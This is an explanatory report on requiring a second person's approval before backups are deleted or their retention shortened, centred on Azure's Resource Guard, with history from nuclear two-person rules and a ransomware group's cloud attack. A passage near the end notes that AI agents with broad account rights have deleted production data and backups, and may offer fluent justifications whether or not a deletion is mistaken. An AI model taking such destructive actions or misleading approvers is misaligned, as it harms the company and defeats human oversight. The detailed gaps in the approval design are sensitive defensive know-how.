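# Multi-person authorization for deleting backups and shortening retention

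## Why deleting a backup or shortening its retention needs a second person

Multi-person authorization is a software-enforced rule that a protected operation runs only after at least one person other than the requester has agreed. Vendors also call it multi-user authorization, multi-party approval, dual approval or four-eyes authorization. It comes from the two-person rule, which forbids anyone from carrying out a critical act alone and is best known for its use in the custody of nuclear weapons. In backup systems, multi-person authorization mostly covers deleting backups and shortening how long the system keeps them. The requester is the person or program that asks for the operation, and the approver is the person or program that allows or refuses it.

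Deleting a backup warrants a second person's approval because a company relies on its backups to recover from other destructive acts. Companies let administrators do many of those acts alone, and each approval takes up a colleague's time. But an administrator who wipes a server by mistake can restore it from last night's copy, whereas a deleted copy can't be restored unless somebody planned for that separately.

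### Recovery points, retention and the people in charge of them

A backup is a copy of data, kept apart from the original so that someone can restore the data after a failure, a mistake or an attack. Backup systems make these copies repeatedly, often once a day. Each stored state is a recovery point, which Microsoft's *Azure Backup glossary* describes as a timestamped copy from which an item can be restored to its state at that moment.

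Azure Backup, Microsoft's cloud backup service, stores recovery points and the policies that govern them in a storage unit called a vault. According to Microsoft, each policy has a schedule, which sets when the service takes backups, and a retention period, which sets how long it keeps each one. Once a recovery point's retention period ends, a routine clean-up deletes it without anyone's approval. This is usually what companies want, because storage costs money and few of them need to keep every daily copy forever.

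Microsoft has three built-in backup roles. A Backup Reader has view-only access. A Backup Operator can run backups and restore from them, but cannot remove backups or manage policies. A Backup Contributor can also remove backups and manage policies, but cannot delete the vault or give other people access. Microsoft therefore already requires the same role for editing a policy as for removing a backup.

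### Shortening retention is deletion by another route

Suppose a company takes one backup a day and keeps each for 365 days. After a year, the vault holds 365 recovery points. If an administrator then cuts the retention to 7 days, Azure applies the change to existing recovery points as well as future ones, so 358 of them expire immediately. According to Microsoft's FAQ *Azure Backup*, the service marks such points for pruning in the next clean-up job and then deletes them. The company loses 98% of its recovery points without anyone issuing a delete command. One policy can also govern many machines, so if this one covers a hundred servers, a single edit expires 35,800 recovery points.

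Shortened retention is easy to miss because backups still run every night and the latest seven are intact, even though nobody can restore the older states. The storage bill may also fall only slowly. According to Microsoft, when a recovery point expires, the service frees the blocks that a later backup has overwritten and merges the rest into the next surviving point.

Recovery often depends on the older backups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the 2025 investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, and 122 days for cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers employed under false pretenses. If only seven days of recovery points remained, a victim who discovered a break-in after 14 days would have no copy from before it. Rubrik's *Zero Trust Data Security Best Practices*, a brief from another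 backup vendor, warns of a more severe case, in which an attacker cuts retention from three years to one day and the system itself deletes everything older than 24 hours.

Products differ in whether shortening retention deletes existing backups. In *Veeam job retention*, a thread LEWISF started on Veeam's user forum, a Veeam product manager confirmed that cutting retention from 90 days to 30 deletes the older backups after the next job run, unless they are immutable. For Azure's backup of blobs (files in cloud object storage), Microsoft applies a new policy only to future recovery points and keeps existing ones for their original term. An approval rule therefore has to fit the product, because an edit that is harmless in one service can destroy a year of history in another.

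Shortening retention can destroy needed backups even when no attacker is involved. Potthast (2026), in *Retention of weekly backup point*, told Microsoft's support forum in April 2026 that he had cut the retention of his weekly backups from 52 weeks to 12 without realizing that this would delete the existing older ones. He urgently needed copies from October 2025 of two file shares, one of them named "taxes". In the same edit he had added monthly retention for 36 months, apparently expecting it to preserve one weekly backup from each past month, which it did not. A Microsoft moderator answered that the system had worked as designed and that the purged backups could not be recovered. The moderator relied largely on documentation for databases, so the explanation may be wrong in some details. The change probably looked like an extension to Potthast, and a second person would have caught the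 mistake only if they knew the clean-up rule better than he did.

### Why attackers go for backups

Ransomware attackers traditionally encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. A victim who can restore from backup has much less reason to buy it. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the security company Sophos, of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations ransomware had hit in the previous year. Among organizations whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to get data back, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. Some did both. These figures show why attackers would target backups, but they don't measure how often attackers do so. Drawing on Mandiant's casework, Kutscher describes a systemic shift in 2025 towards "recovery denial", in which ransomware groups went after backup infrastructure and deleted backup objects from cloud storage.

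Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes one such attack from start to finish. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that has extorted money since at least 2021. Its victim was a large enterprise with several subsidiaries, and the group already controlled part of the company's internal network. It first tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users but failed because those accounts required multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. Then it found a non-human account that had no second factor registered and held the Global Administrator role, the highest in the company's cloud directory. The group reset that account's password on the internal network, waited for the routine synchronization to copy it to the cloud, signed in, and registered its own second factor.

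The administration portal also accepted only certain company machines, so the group moved through the network until it found one of them. From there it gave itself the Owner role over all the company's Azure subscriptions and copied the data to its own servers. It then deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, containers in backup vaults and, above all, storage accounts.

Some deletions failed because the company had put resource locks, which block deletion, on certain items and immutability policies on some of its storage. The group had the Owner role, which let it delete many of those locks and policies. Where immutability policies still blocked deletion, it tried encrypting the data with a new key and then deleting the key. That did not work well either, because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. The group then sent its ransom demand over Microsoft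 Teams from a compromised user's account.

The group stole the data first, then destroyed the means of recovery, including backups, before it asked for money. Once it held the Owner role, it could switch off almost every protection that stood in its way.

### What happens when someone misuses an administrator's credentials

Stronger sign-in security would have helped against Storm-0501, which got in through an account with no second factor, but it is not a complete defense. Sophos found that stolen or otherwise compromised credentials were the root cause of 23% of the attacks in its survey, and in 97% of those cases the organization had multifactor authentication switched on somewhere. A careful company will assume that someone will eventually misuse an administrator's rights, and will plan for it. Backup products offer three safeguards for that case.

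Soft delete keeps deleted backups recoverable for a fixed period, which in Azure is 14 days by default and at most 180, according to Microsoft. It also holds recovery points that expire because somebody shortened retention, and an administrator can bring them back by raising the retention again. Soft delete only helps if someone notices before the period ends, and 14 days is short for that. Microsoft recommends more than 35. Soft delete does not cover the log recovery points of SQL Server and SAP HANA databases, or "operational" backups of Azure file shares, which stay outside the vault. The lack of cover for operational backups may be why nothing remained of Potthast's copies. In regions where Microsoft's compulsory version of soft delete is still in preview, a caller using an older API can turn soft delete off and delete backups immediately.

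Immutability prevents anyone from deleting or changing a recovery point before its retention ends. Microsoft describes three immutability states for an Azure vault: disabled, enabled, and enabled and locked. Both enabled states block early deletion and retention cuts, whether an administrator edits the policy or replaces it with a shorter one, but they allow retention to be lengthened. If immutability is enabled but not locked, a Backup Contributor can turn it off, and so can an intruder with that person's password, much as Storm-0501 did with the storage policies it found. Once the vault is locked, no administrator can turn immutability off.

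The drawback of locking is that it also restricts honest administrators. If someone types 3,650 days instead of 365 and then locks the vault, the company must store every backup made under that policy for ten years, and it cannot cancel the Azure subscription in the meantime. Microsoft therefore advises customers to leave the vault unlocked while their policies are unsettled or they expect to delete backups.

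Multi-person authorization requires a second person to review and approve a request to delete a backup or shorten its retention. A company can still delete backups for legitimate reasons, but the requester's credentials are no longer enough. Microsoft warns that without this control, any compromised user with Backup Contributor access can cause data loss by changing backup policies or disabling immutability. When approval is required, an intruder must also deceive the approver or take over the approver's account.

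Besides taking over the administrator account, Storm-0501 registered a directory of its own as a trusted source of identities, which let it sign in as almost any user of the company. If the approvers' accounts had been in the same directory, the group might have been able to make a request as one person and approve it as another. The second person therefore needs an account that the first person's rights do not reach. Of the four kinds of deletion that Microsoft lists, only the removal of vault containers involved a backup vault, so an approval rule on the vault would not have protected the snapshots, the restore points outside the vault or the storage accounts.

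Microsoft presents multi-person authorization as an addition to soft delete and immutability, not a substitute for them. It rates a vault "Fair" with multi-person authorization alone and "Good" with soft delete or locked immutability alone. The top rating, "Excellent", requires multi-person authorization plus either soft delete or immutability in a form that nobody can reverse. These ratings are a vendor's assessment of its own features, not a measurement, but the order makes sense because one mistaken approval is enough to lose the data when approval is the only safeguard.

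### Careless administrators, intruders and AI agents

How much the approver adds depends on who is making the request. A careless administrator such as Potthast is authorized to make the change and believes it is right, so calling him to confirm that he sent the request won't catch the mistake. The approver has to work out what the change will do, which in Potthast's case meant seeing that "12 weeks" would delete existing data.

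An intruder with stolen credentials is in some ways easier to stop, because the approver isn't expecting the request and may expose it by phoning the account's real owner. But the intruder may persuade the approver first. Kutscher reports that voice phishing, in which attackers talk employees into giving them access, was the second most common way into a network in 2025, at 11% of intrusions, and that some groups routinely call IT help desks. Attackers who can talk a help desk into resetting a password can presumably try the same on whoever approves deletions.

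An AI agent, a program in which a language model decides which commands to run, acts under credentials that someone has delegated to it. These often belong to a service account, an identity used by a program instead of a person. Rubrik tells customers to use service accounts for automation, with a separate one for each application and no more rights than the task needs. An agent whose account has wider rights can delete backups without stealing credentials, and agents have already deleted production data and backups that way. The approver receives the agent's request from a valid account during routine work. There may be no person to call about it, and if the approver asks the agent for a reason, it will produce a fluent one whether or not the deletion is a mistake.

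## The two-person rule, from nuclear weapons to backup standards

An administrator who approves a colleague's deletion does only a small part of what the US military expects of the second person near a nuclear weapon. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out those duties. Its version of the rule, called the two-person concept, aims to minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a weapon. An earlier Air Force instruction, from 2013, aimed to ensure that a lone individual could not do so at all.

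### Two people around a weapon

Nobody may be alone in the "no-lone zones" that the Air Force marks out around weapons and their critical components. A team there has at least two people whom the commander has authorized for the task. Each must know the safety requirements of the work and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Each must also score at least 80% on a closed-book test and repeat the training every 15 months. If one begins a wrong procedure, the other must stop it immediately and then report it.

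The Air Force treats the opportunity to tamper as a violation in itself. Anyone who finds that a person in a no-lone zone had the chance to damage a weapon while alone must report it, even if nothing happened. A technician may briefly go out of sight where nothing critical is within reach. When crews have removed the critical components from a launch control point for maintenance, one qualified person may watch the door if two combination locks secure the entrance and no one knows both combinations.

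Launching a missile also takes two people, and here the equipment enforces the rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers on duty in an underground launch center to authenticate an order before they act on it. The crew then turns a key and three other switches simultaneously, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a missile wing's public affairs office. The two launch keys are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) require that no single operator be able to send the launch command for any ground-launched missile.

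All this produces a single "launch vote". Wiese reports that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, but the safety rules put a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote, so that other crews have time to notice it and cancel it. Presumably a lone vote would take effect if nobody canceled it, which would allow the last surviving crew to carry out a genuine order. Wiese adds that several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

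The Air Force lets one of the two officers sleep on duty. But both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act in some situations, such as when the container with the authentication codes is unlocked, when someone may have compromised the codes, or when an outsider other than a few senior commanders is in the room.

### What the rule assumes about the two people

These manuals assume that both people are competent, physically present and acting independently. The Air Force partly builds that independence into the equipment. On aircraft with several crew members, the controls for consenting to the use of a nuclear weapon must be physically separated, and each needs a separate action by a different person. Under the staffing rules, two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone can't count as the partner of someone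 inside it.

The last assumption is that both people are trustworthy. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), officials screen everyone before they start nuclear duties and keep evaluating them afterwards. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. They must also report anything that may affect their own reliability or a colleague's. A commander's certifying official can suspend them at once. It is hard to tell how well such screening predicts misconduct. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, recounts that a TransUnion representative told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the credit bureau had no research linking credit reports to the likelihood of fraud.

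Pedersen traces the rule to the protection of money, well before nuclear weapons. In 1855 a British railway company shipped gold in safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves, helped by company employees, copied one key in London and the other from an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an insider told robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and the robbers poured flammable liquid over both. In the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, criminals threatened the families of two bank officials who had keys to the vault.

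In the last two cases, the attackers identified both keyholders and coerced them. Pedersen notes that the historical documents call for keyholders who are honest and prudent, but never for people who are hard to coerce. A second keyholder makes a robbery take more work, especially when the attackers don't know who that keyholder is.

### From two keys to two administrators

In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the rule into a design principle called separation of privilege. They argued that a two-key lock is more robust than a single-key lock, and credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Once different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples from outside computing were bank deposit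 boxes and nuclear weapons. The claim about deception depends on the keyholders having separate sources of information, because one false story can deceive both if the approver knows only what the requester has told them.

David Clark and David Wilson applied a related idea, separation of duty, to commercial systems in 1987. They divided a process into steps and gave them to different people. In a purchase, for example, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes payment, so a thief who orders goods that never arrive can't also confirm the delivery. The weakness is collusion. NIST, the US standards agency, claims only that separation of duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", in an entry reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that would-be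 conspirators can't count on being paired.

Cryptographic keys allow a stricter form of the rule. The Air Force lets no individual have a combination of missile codes that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Pedersen describes how Adi Shamir did something similar mathematically in 1979, by splitting a secret into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to recover it. For *k* = 2, the method amounts to drawing a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and giving each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point fits every possible secret equally well. For larger *k*, a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 replaces the line.

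If *k* is smaller than *n*, the loss of one share locks nobody out. The opposite arrangement hurt San Francisco in 2008, when Terry Childs, the only administrator with the passwords to the city's network, refused to hand them over. An approval rule in backup software can also require *k* out of *n* people, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee. The software can already delete the data and only checks for approval first, so anyone who can reconfigure the software or reach the storage beneath it can bypass the approval.

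Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, whose work Pedersen summarizes, tried a more demanding arrangement for system administration. In their system, ISE-T, a second administrator independently makes the same change on a copy of the system instead of approving the first one's change. The software accepts the change only if the two results match. When the researchers asked users to plant back doors (hidden ways in), every user chose a different one, so ISE-T detected them all. The test was favorable because the users weren't working together, and Pedersen points out that the system alone wouldn't stop colluding administrators. It would also miss a shared misunderstanding. If Potthast and a colleague had each set weekly retention to 12 weeks as instructed, their settings would have matched.

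The best-known use of the two-person rule for administrators followed Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, had copied large numbers of classified documents. That month the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for its system administrators. The measure was a response to copying rather than deletion, but backup systems have the same problem, because the broad rights administrators need for ordinary work also let them do great harm.

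### What NIST asks for when someone deletes a backup

The US government's standard for backups is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards for federal systems. Control CP-9(7), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for deleting or destroying the backup information it designates. Under NIST's guidance, two qualified people must carry out the task, and they should have the skills or expertise to determine whether the proposed deletion reflects the organization's policies and procedures.

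This is close to the Air Force's requirement that each person be able to recognize an incorrect act. Someone checking Potthast's edit would have needed to know Azure's clean-up rule and how far back the company wanted to be able to restore. But NIST mentions skill only in its explanatory guidance. The control itself is a single sentence, and software could satisfy it by collecting approvals from two people who understand nothing about retention.

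The control also doesn't mention retention, so an organization that reads "deletion" narrowly could require two people for the delete command and still let one person shorten retention. NIST doesn't expect every agency to adopt the control, either. It sets baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and the nist-mapper listing includes CP-9(7) in none of them, but includes backup testing and encryption in both the moderate and high baselines.

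To reduce the risk of collusion, NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty among different people. Rotation helps only if the requester can't choose the approver. Suppose a company has ten approvers, each with a 2% chance of being willing to collude. If the software assigns one at random, a dishonest requester gets a willing approver 2% of the time. If any of the ten may take the request, the requester needs to find only one willing person, and the chance that the pool includes at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. A larger pool speeds up approvals but makes collusion easier, unless the software picks the approver or requires more than one.

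NIST's broader control for privileged commands, AC-3(2), also covers emergencies. Under its earlier wording, which the security company Tenable reproduces, organizations "do not require" dual authorization when immediate responses are necessary for public and environmental safety. Under the softer current wording, in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, organizations should consider the risk of using it in such cases. An operator who has to shut down a leaking chemical plant, for example, shouldn't have to wait for a colleague's approval.

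Deleting a backup is rarely urgent. The most common urgent reason may be a full disk that prevents tonight's backup from running, and a company can usually add storage. The Air Force's emergency rules are a useful model. A commander may deviate from many safety rules in an emergency and must report it afterwards, but no emergency permits anyone to fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A company could likewise let one person act alone to restore service but still require two for anything irreversible.

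### When the second person is a remote approver

The 12 feet between the launch keys prevents one person from turning both at once. Backup products lack this protection because the approver is usually somewhere else and approves by clicking a button, so one intruder signed in to both accounts could act as both people. These products have to rely on keeping the accounts separate instead, as Azure's design does by having someone else hold a second permission.

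A remote approver also can't watch the work and interrupt it, as a member of a nuclear team can. The approver sees only a description of the change before the software carries it out, so the protection depends heavily on how clearly that description states what the change will delete.

A company can keep approvers competent only through training and careful appointments, because the software can check whether an account has the right to approve but not whether its owner understands retention. Screening is mostly reduced to the checks the company made when it hired them. Few employers could demand medical and credit records from everyone who approves a deletion.

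Two people may be more independent if they work apart. Missile officers share a small room for long shifts, while a remote approver can work in another department and report to a different manager. An attacker would also have to find both people to coerce them, which is harder if the software picks the approver only after the request arrives. But a remote approver may know little about the system and rely on the requester's explanation. Research on double-checking in hospitals also gives reason to doubt that second checkers are as independent as the rules intend.

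The missile crews' power to cancel a lone vote within 30 minutes is easier to apply to backups. Soft delete gives a company a similar chance to cancel a deletion, for 14 days by default in Azure. But the Air Force staffs its launch centers around the clock, and its design criteria require a light and a sound in every center when anybody tries to operate the launch controls. The 14 days give a company little protection if the only person who receives the alert is the one who ordered the deletion.

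## Azure Backup: a second permission held by someone else

Before Azure carries out an operation, it checks the caller's role on the object the operation would change. For example, the Backup Contributor role on a vault allows its holder to delete the vault's backups. Microsoft's form of multi-person authorization also requires the caller to hold a role on a separate object, the Resource Guard, which a different administrator owns. That administrator approves a request by granting the caller that role for a limited time.

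*Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard*, a post on the blog Journey of the Geek, explains why a Resource Guard is useful. Azure requires the vault that holds a virtual machine's backups to be in the same subscription as the machine. A subscription is the container in which a customer groups and pays for Azure resources, and a role on the subscription applies to everything in it. An intruder who becomes the subscription's Owner can therefore destroy both the machines and their backups. The guard can be in a different subscription or a different tenant, a separate directory of user accounts with its own subscriptions.

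### Setting up the guard

In Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, the vault administrator manages the backups, and a different person, the security administrator, owns the Resource Guard. The security administrator creates the guard in the same Azure region as the vault, chooses which operations it protects, and gives the vault administrator the Reader role on it. A Reader can see the guard and link a vault to it, but cannot run protected operations. Once the vault administrator has linked the vault, Azure Resource Manager, the service that handles management requests in Azure, refuses a protected operation unless the caller has sufficient rights on both the vault and the guard.

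Journey of the Geek (2022) tested this with a user who had extensive rights on a vault but no suitable role on the guard, which was in another tenant. Azure therefore blocked the user from editing a backup policy. The test confirms that a correctly configured guard stops a straightforward attempt, but it didn't include attempts to get around the guard.

Multi-user authorization doesn't protect a new vault until someone links the vault to a Resource Guard. A reader of Nemnom's *Protect Critical Backup Operations with Multi-User Authorization for Azure Backup* asked how to automate this step. Nemnom knew of no built-in way and suggested options including a script that runs whenever someone creates a vault. Microsoft supplies policies that report vaults without multi-user authorization, but these policies don't create the link.

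### Which operations the guard protects

Microsoft's newest list, in *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, has two mandatory operations and nine optional ones. It applies to Recovery Services vaults, the type that holds backups of virtual machines.

| Operation | Default | What the caller would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Disable soft delete or security features | Mandatory | Removing the period in which the company can recover deleted backups, or other security settings |
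| Remove MUA protection | Mandatory | Unlinking the vault from its guard |
| Delete protection | On | Stopping an item's backups and deleting all its recovery points |
| Modify protection | On | Adding a new policy with shorter retention or less frequent backups |
| Modify policy | On | Editing a policy to shorten retention or make backups less frequent |
| Get backup security PIN | On | Changing the security PIN of the MARS agent, Microsoft's backup software for individual Windows machines |
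| Modify encryption settings | On | Changing the customer's encryption key, or replacing Microsoft's key with the customer's own |
| Stop backup and retain data | On | Stopping new backups but keeping the existing ones |
| Disable immutability | On | Turning off the vault's immutability setting |
| Delete hybrid container | On | Deleting the containers for on-premises backup servers and machines, with their backup data |
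| Restore | Off | Restoring from a backup |

Two of the entries cover shortened retention, because an administrator can either edit a policy or switch to one with shorter retention. Potthast's change from 52 weeks to 12 would have counted as "Modify policy", so a guard with default settings would have blocked it until somebody approved it.

Microsoft's older lists of protected operations are shorter. The feature became generally available in July 2022 with six, and the overview page still lists eight, omitting encryption changes, hybrid containers and restores. It is less clear which operations are protected for Backup vaults, a separate vault type that holds backups of blobs, among other things. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* lists only one optional operation for that type, deleting a backup instance (the backups of one item). Elsewhere,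 Microsoft includes policy changes among the protected operations without distinguishing between the two vault types. The configuration guide strongly recommends testing the setup after enabling it, and a company with Backup vaults should try shortening retention as part of that test.

The security administrator can exclude any of the nine optional operations, but an exclusion applies to every vault linked to the guard. For example, letting the administrators of a test vault stop a backup without approval also removes that requirement for any production vaults linked to the same guard.

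Restores do not require the second permission by default, presumably because a company that needs its backups often needs them urgently. However, Microsoft recommends treating restores as critical operations because they can expose sensitive data, for example when an intruder restores a database to a machine they control. Requiring the permission for restores protects confidentiality but does not help prevent deletion.

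### A request to shorten retention, step by step

Suppose a vault administrator wants to cut the retention of a file server's daily backups from 365 days to 90. The guard is in another tenant, and the company uses Privileged Identity Management (PIM), Microsoft's system for granting temporary rights.

The security administrator has already made the vault administrator "eligible" for a role on the guard called Backup MUA Operator, where MUA stands for multi-user authorization. An eligible person doesn't hold the role but may ask to activate it. The request then goes through these steps, which the Microsoft configuration guide and the PIM documentation describe:

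1. The vault administrator tries to save the shorter policy. Azure Resource Manager finds no sufficient role on the guard and refuses.
2. The administrator opens PIM in the guard's tenant, where they have a guest account, and selects the role. They enter a reason and a duration, up to a maximum that the company has set.
3. PIM emails the approvers. One of them opens the request, types a justification of their own and approves it. According to Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*, a request that nobody approves within 24 hours lapses, and the company can't change that limit.
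4. PIM gives the administrator the role, usually within seconds.
5. The administrator returns to the vault, signs in to the guard's tenant and saves the policy again. Azure Resource Manager finds the role on the guard and lets the change through.
6. PIM withdraws the role when the approved period ends.

Changes made during the period remain after it ends. Once the policy has changed, 275 of the 365 daily recovery points have expired, and the clean-up job will process them even if the administrator no longer holds the role. If the approver changes their mind, the company has to rely on soft delete. Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* also warns that an application that has cached a person's role may keep granting access after PIM removes the role, depending on how the application works.

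Some setups have a guard but no second person to approve requests. PIM may have no approver configured by default, and according to the configuration guide, it then approves every request automatically. The vault administrator would still have to activate the role and type a reason, so the process would look much like a real approval.

The guide itself could lead a company into this mistake. In its instructions for Backup vaults, the security administrator makes the vault administrator eligible for Backup MUA Operator, but then sets up approvers for a different role, Contributor. PIM keeps separate settings for each role, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. Anyone who follows the instructions literally would apparently require approval for a role nobody is requesting, while requests for Backup MUA Operator would go through automatically.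 The guide's instructions for Recovery Services vaults name the right role in both places.

Companies that don't use PIM can have the security administrator assign the role by hand and remove it afterwards. If the security administrator forgets to remove it, the vault administrator won't need anyone's approval next time.

Adding approvers gets requests answered sooner but doesn't increase the number of approvals required. Microsoft recommends at least two approvers for each role, to reduce workload. According to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*, the first approver to answer a request to join a group decides it for all the approvers. If PIM treats Azure roles the same way, one approval is always enough, and a dishonest requester needs only one willing approver. But having only one approver isn't practical either. In a comment on Microsoft's 2022 announcement,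 a reader asked how a lone security administrator was supposed to cover an operation that runs around the clock.

### The approver lends a role, not permission for one deletion

The vault administrator in the example asked to shorten one policy, but the Backup MUA Operator role allows much more. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Storage* defines the role as three permissions, two of which only allow reading. The third, `Microsoft.DataProtection/*/action`, covers all the protected operations because the asterisk matches anything.

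Azure distinguishes between the operations internally. *Protecting of Critical operations of backup using Azure Resource Guard*, a blog post written while the feature was in preview, lists a separate request type on the guard for each operation, such as `deleteProtectedItemRequests` for deleting backups and `disableSoftDeleteRequests` for turning off soft delete. A company might therefore be able to define its own narrower role, but Microsoft's guides to multi-user authorization don't describe one.

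The role can also cover more than one vault, because it applies to the guard and several vaults can share a guard. PIM lets a requester narrow a role's scope, for example from a whole subscription to a single resource, but here the smallest resource is the guard itself. Until the role expires, its holder can therefore run any protected operation on any vault linked to that guard, as long as they also have the necessary rights on the vault. Microsoft's guides don't state this outright, although the configuration guide comes close when it says that the administrator can "perform protected operations for the requested period".

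If 20 vaults share the guard and the approver grants the role for eight hours, the vault administrator can shorten the file server's retention and then delete every backup in all 20 vaults that has no other protection. They can also turn off soft delete wherever the company hasn't made it irreversible, or unlink all 20 vaults from the guard. Unlinking may be worse, because it lasts after the role expires. Until the company notices and restores the links, anyone with Backup Contributor rights can delete backups without a second person's approval.

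An intruder who controls the vault administrator's account doesn't have to ask for approval. They can wait until the real administrator makes a genuine request, then use the role once an approver has granted it. This weakens one of Microsoft's main claims for the feature, that "A compromised backup administrator credential alone can't destroy the backup infrastructure." The claim is true while no role is active. Once a role is active, the attack could be quick. In an exercise Microsoft wrote about a fictional company, Contoso, an attacker with one stolen Backup Contributor account weakened the protections, deleted the backups, removed the vault and deployed ransomware within 30 minutes.

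Companies can reduce the risk by keeping activations short. Microsoft's sample request for an AI agent is for ten minutes, which would be enough for most policy edits, although a script can delete a lot in that time. A separate guard for each important vault would probably help more, because an approval or an excluded operation for the file server's vault would then not affect the others. Companies would, however, have more guards to manage and more requests to approve.

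Granting a role helps when there is a lot of legitimate work to do. An administrator retiring 50 servers needs one approval instead of 50, and an approver with fewer requests has more time to examine each. In Veeam, a second administrator approves each deletion instead.

### What the approver sees

According to Microsoft's page on configuring multi-user authorization, the request "includes context about the operation" along with the requester's identity. The PIM documentation shows that the system itself provides little of that context. The requester fills in the role, its scope, a start time, a duration and a reason. PIM's record also includes the requester's name and email address and space for a ticket number, but it has no field for the vault, the policy, the old and new retention or the number of recovery points that will expire. In Nemnom's walkthrough of a request in an earlier version,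 the security administrator saw that the backup administrator was asking to activate the Contributor role.

The approver learns about the planned change only from the requester. Potthast might have written that he was adding 36 months of monthly backups, which was true and sounds like an improvement. The approver would not have learned from the form that the same edit was about to delete older weekly backups. The security administrator can require a ticket number, and the ticket may describe the change in detail, but Azure doesn't limit the requester to that change. A person could get approval for a ticket about one server and then delete the backups of another.

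To judge the request properly, the approver has to open the vault and look at the policy. Putting the approver in a separate tenant keeps the two people most independent, but a security administrator there doesn't automatically have access to the vault and may have to decide without seeing the policy. Giving approvers the view-only Backup Reader role on the vault would fix this at little risk.

### Same subscription, another subscription or another tenant

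A guard in the same subscription as the vault is the easiest to set up and gives what Microsoft calls the least isolation. It stops someone whose rights are limited to the vault, but not an Owner or Contributor of the subscription, who has the same role on the guard. This is the problem Journey of the Geek raised.

If the guard is moved to another subscription in the same tenant, being Owner of the production subscription no longer gives control of it. Microsoft rates this as medium isolation and recommends it in its Contoso example. However, some people have rights over both subscriptions. Azure customers can collect subscriptions into management groups, and a role on a group applies to every subscription in it. As Global Administrator, Storm-0501 could even make itself Owner of all the company's subscriptions, including any set aside for a guard.

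Microsoft's best-practice guide therefore recommends a separate tenant, which gives the maximum isolation. The intruders would then gain no rights over the guard by controlling the production directory. They could still take over the vault administrator's account and use its guest access to send a request, but someone in the other tenant would have to approve it.

This works only if the approvers' accounts belong to the second tenant. Guests normally sign in through their home directory, so if the company invites its production staff into the second tenant as approvers, an intruder who controls the production directory can sign in as one of them and approve the request. The company must also run and secure a second directory, and Microsoft concedes that the arrangement is relatively difficult to test. But neither of the easier placements is enough for a company that plans for the loss of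 a Global Administrator's account.

### What the guard does not stop

The vault administrator must not permanently hold any role on the guard that lets them act without approval. Microsoft lists Contributor, Backup MUA Operator and Backup MUA Admin, which is intended for the guard's owner. Owner and User Access Administrator belong on the list too, because both let their holder change PIM's settings for the guard, including whether requests need approval.

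Companies that adopted the feature early should also check which role their security administrators grant for approved operations. In 2022 Microsoft told administrators to grant Contributor temporarily, which, unlike Backup MUA Operator, lets its holder delete the Resource Guard itself.

Microsoft allows one person in a small organization to fill several of the roles, provided they use a separate account for each. This gives some protection against an intruder who steals only one of the passwords. But the same person makes and approves the request, so this isn't multi-person authorization. Someone who misunderstands a retention rule when making a request will still misunderstand it when approving the request, and a dishonest administrator only has to sign in again. An intruder on that person's laptop may be able to reach both accounts.

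The guard covers only operations on backups in the vault. Microsoft says it does not cover actions taken directly on the data source, which is the machine or database being backed up. An administrator can therefore delete a production server without approval, even when the guard protects every backup of it. This limit is reasonable because the company can restore the server from the vault, but the guard does not protect copies that never enter a vault, such as the disk snapshots that Storm-0501 deleted.

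Encryption keys may leave another gap. Some companies encrypt their backups with a key they manage themselves in Azure Key Vault, a separate service. The guard protects the vault's encryption settings, so an administrator needs approval to switch to a different key. But deleting the existing key in Key Vault isn't among the eleven protected operations, and the company can't read its backups without that key. These companies need to protect the key as carefully as the backups.

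### Service accounts and AI agents

Microsoft recommends giving service accounts used for automation only the Backup Operator role on the vault. That role doesn't permit deleting backup data, so automated jobs never need approval to do so. In the Contoso example, only two named people have Backup Contributor rights, so only they can request destructive operations.

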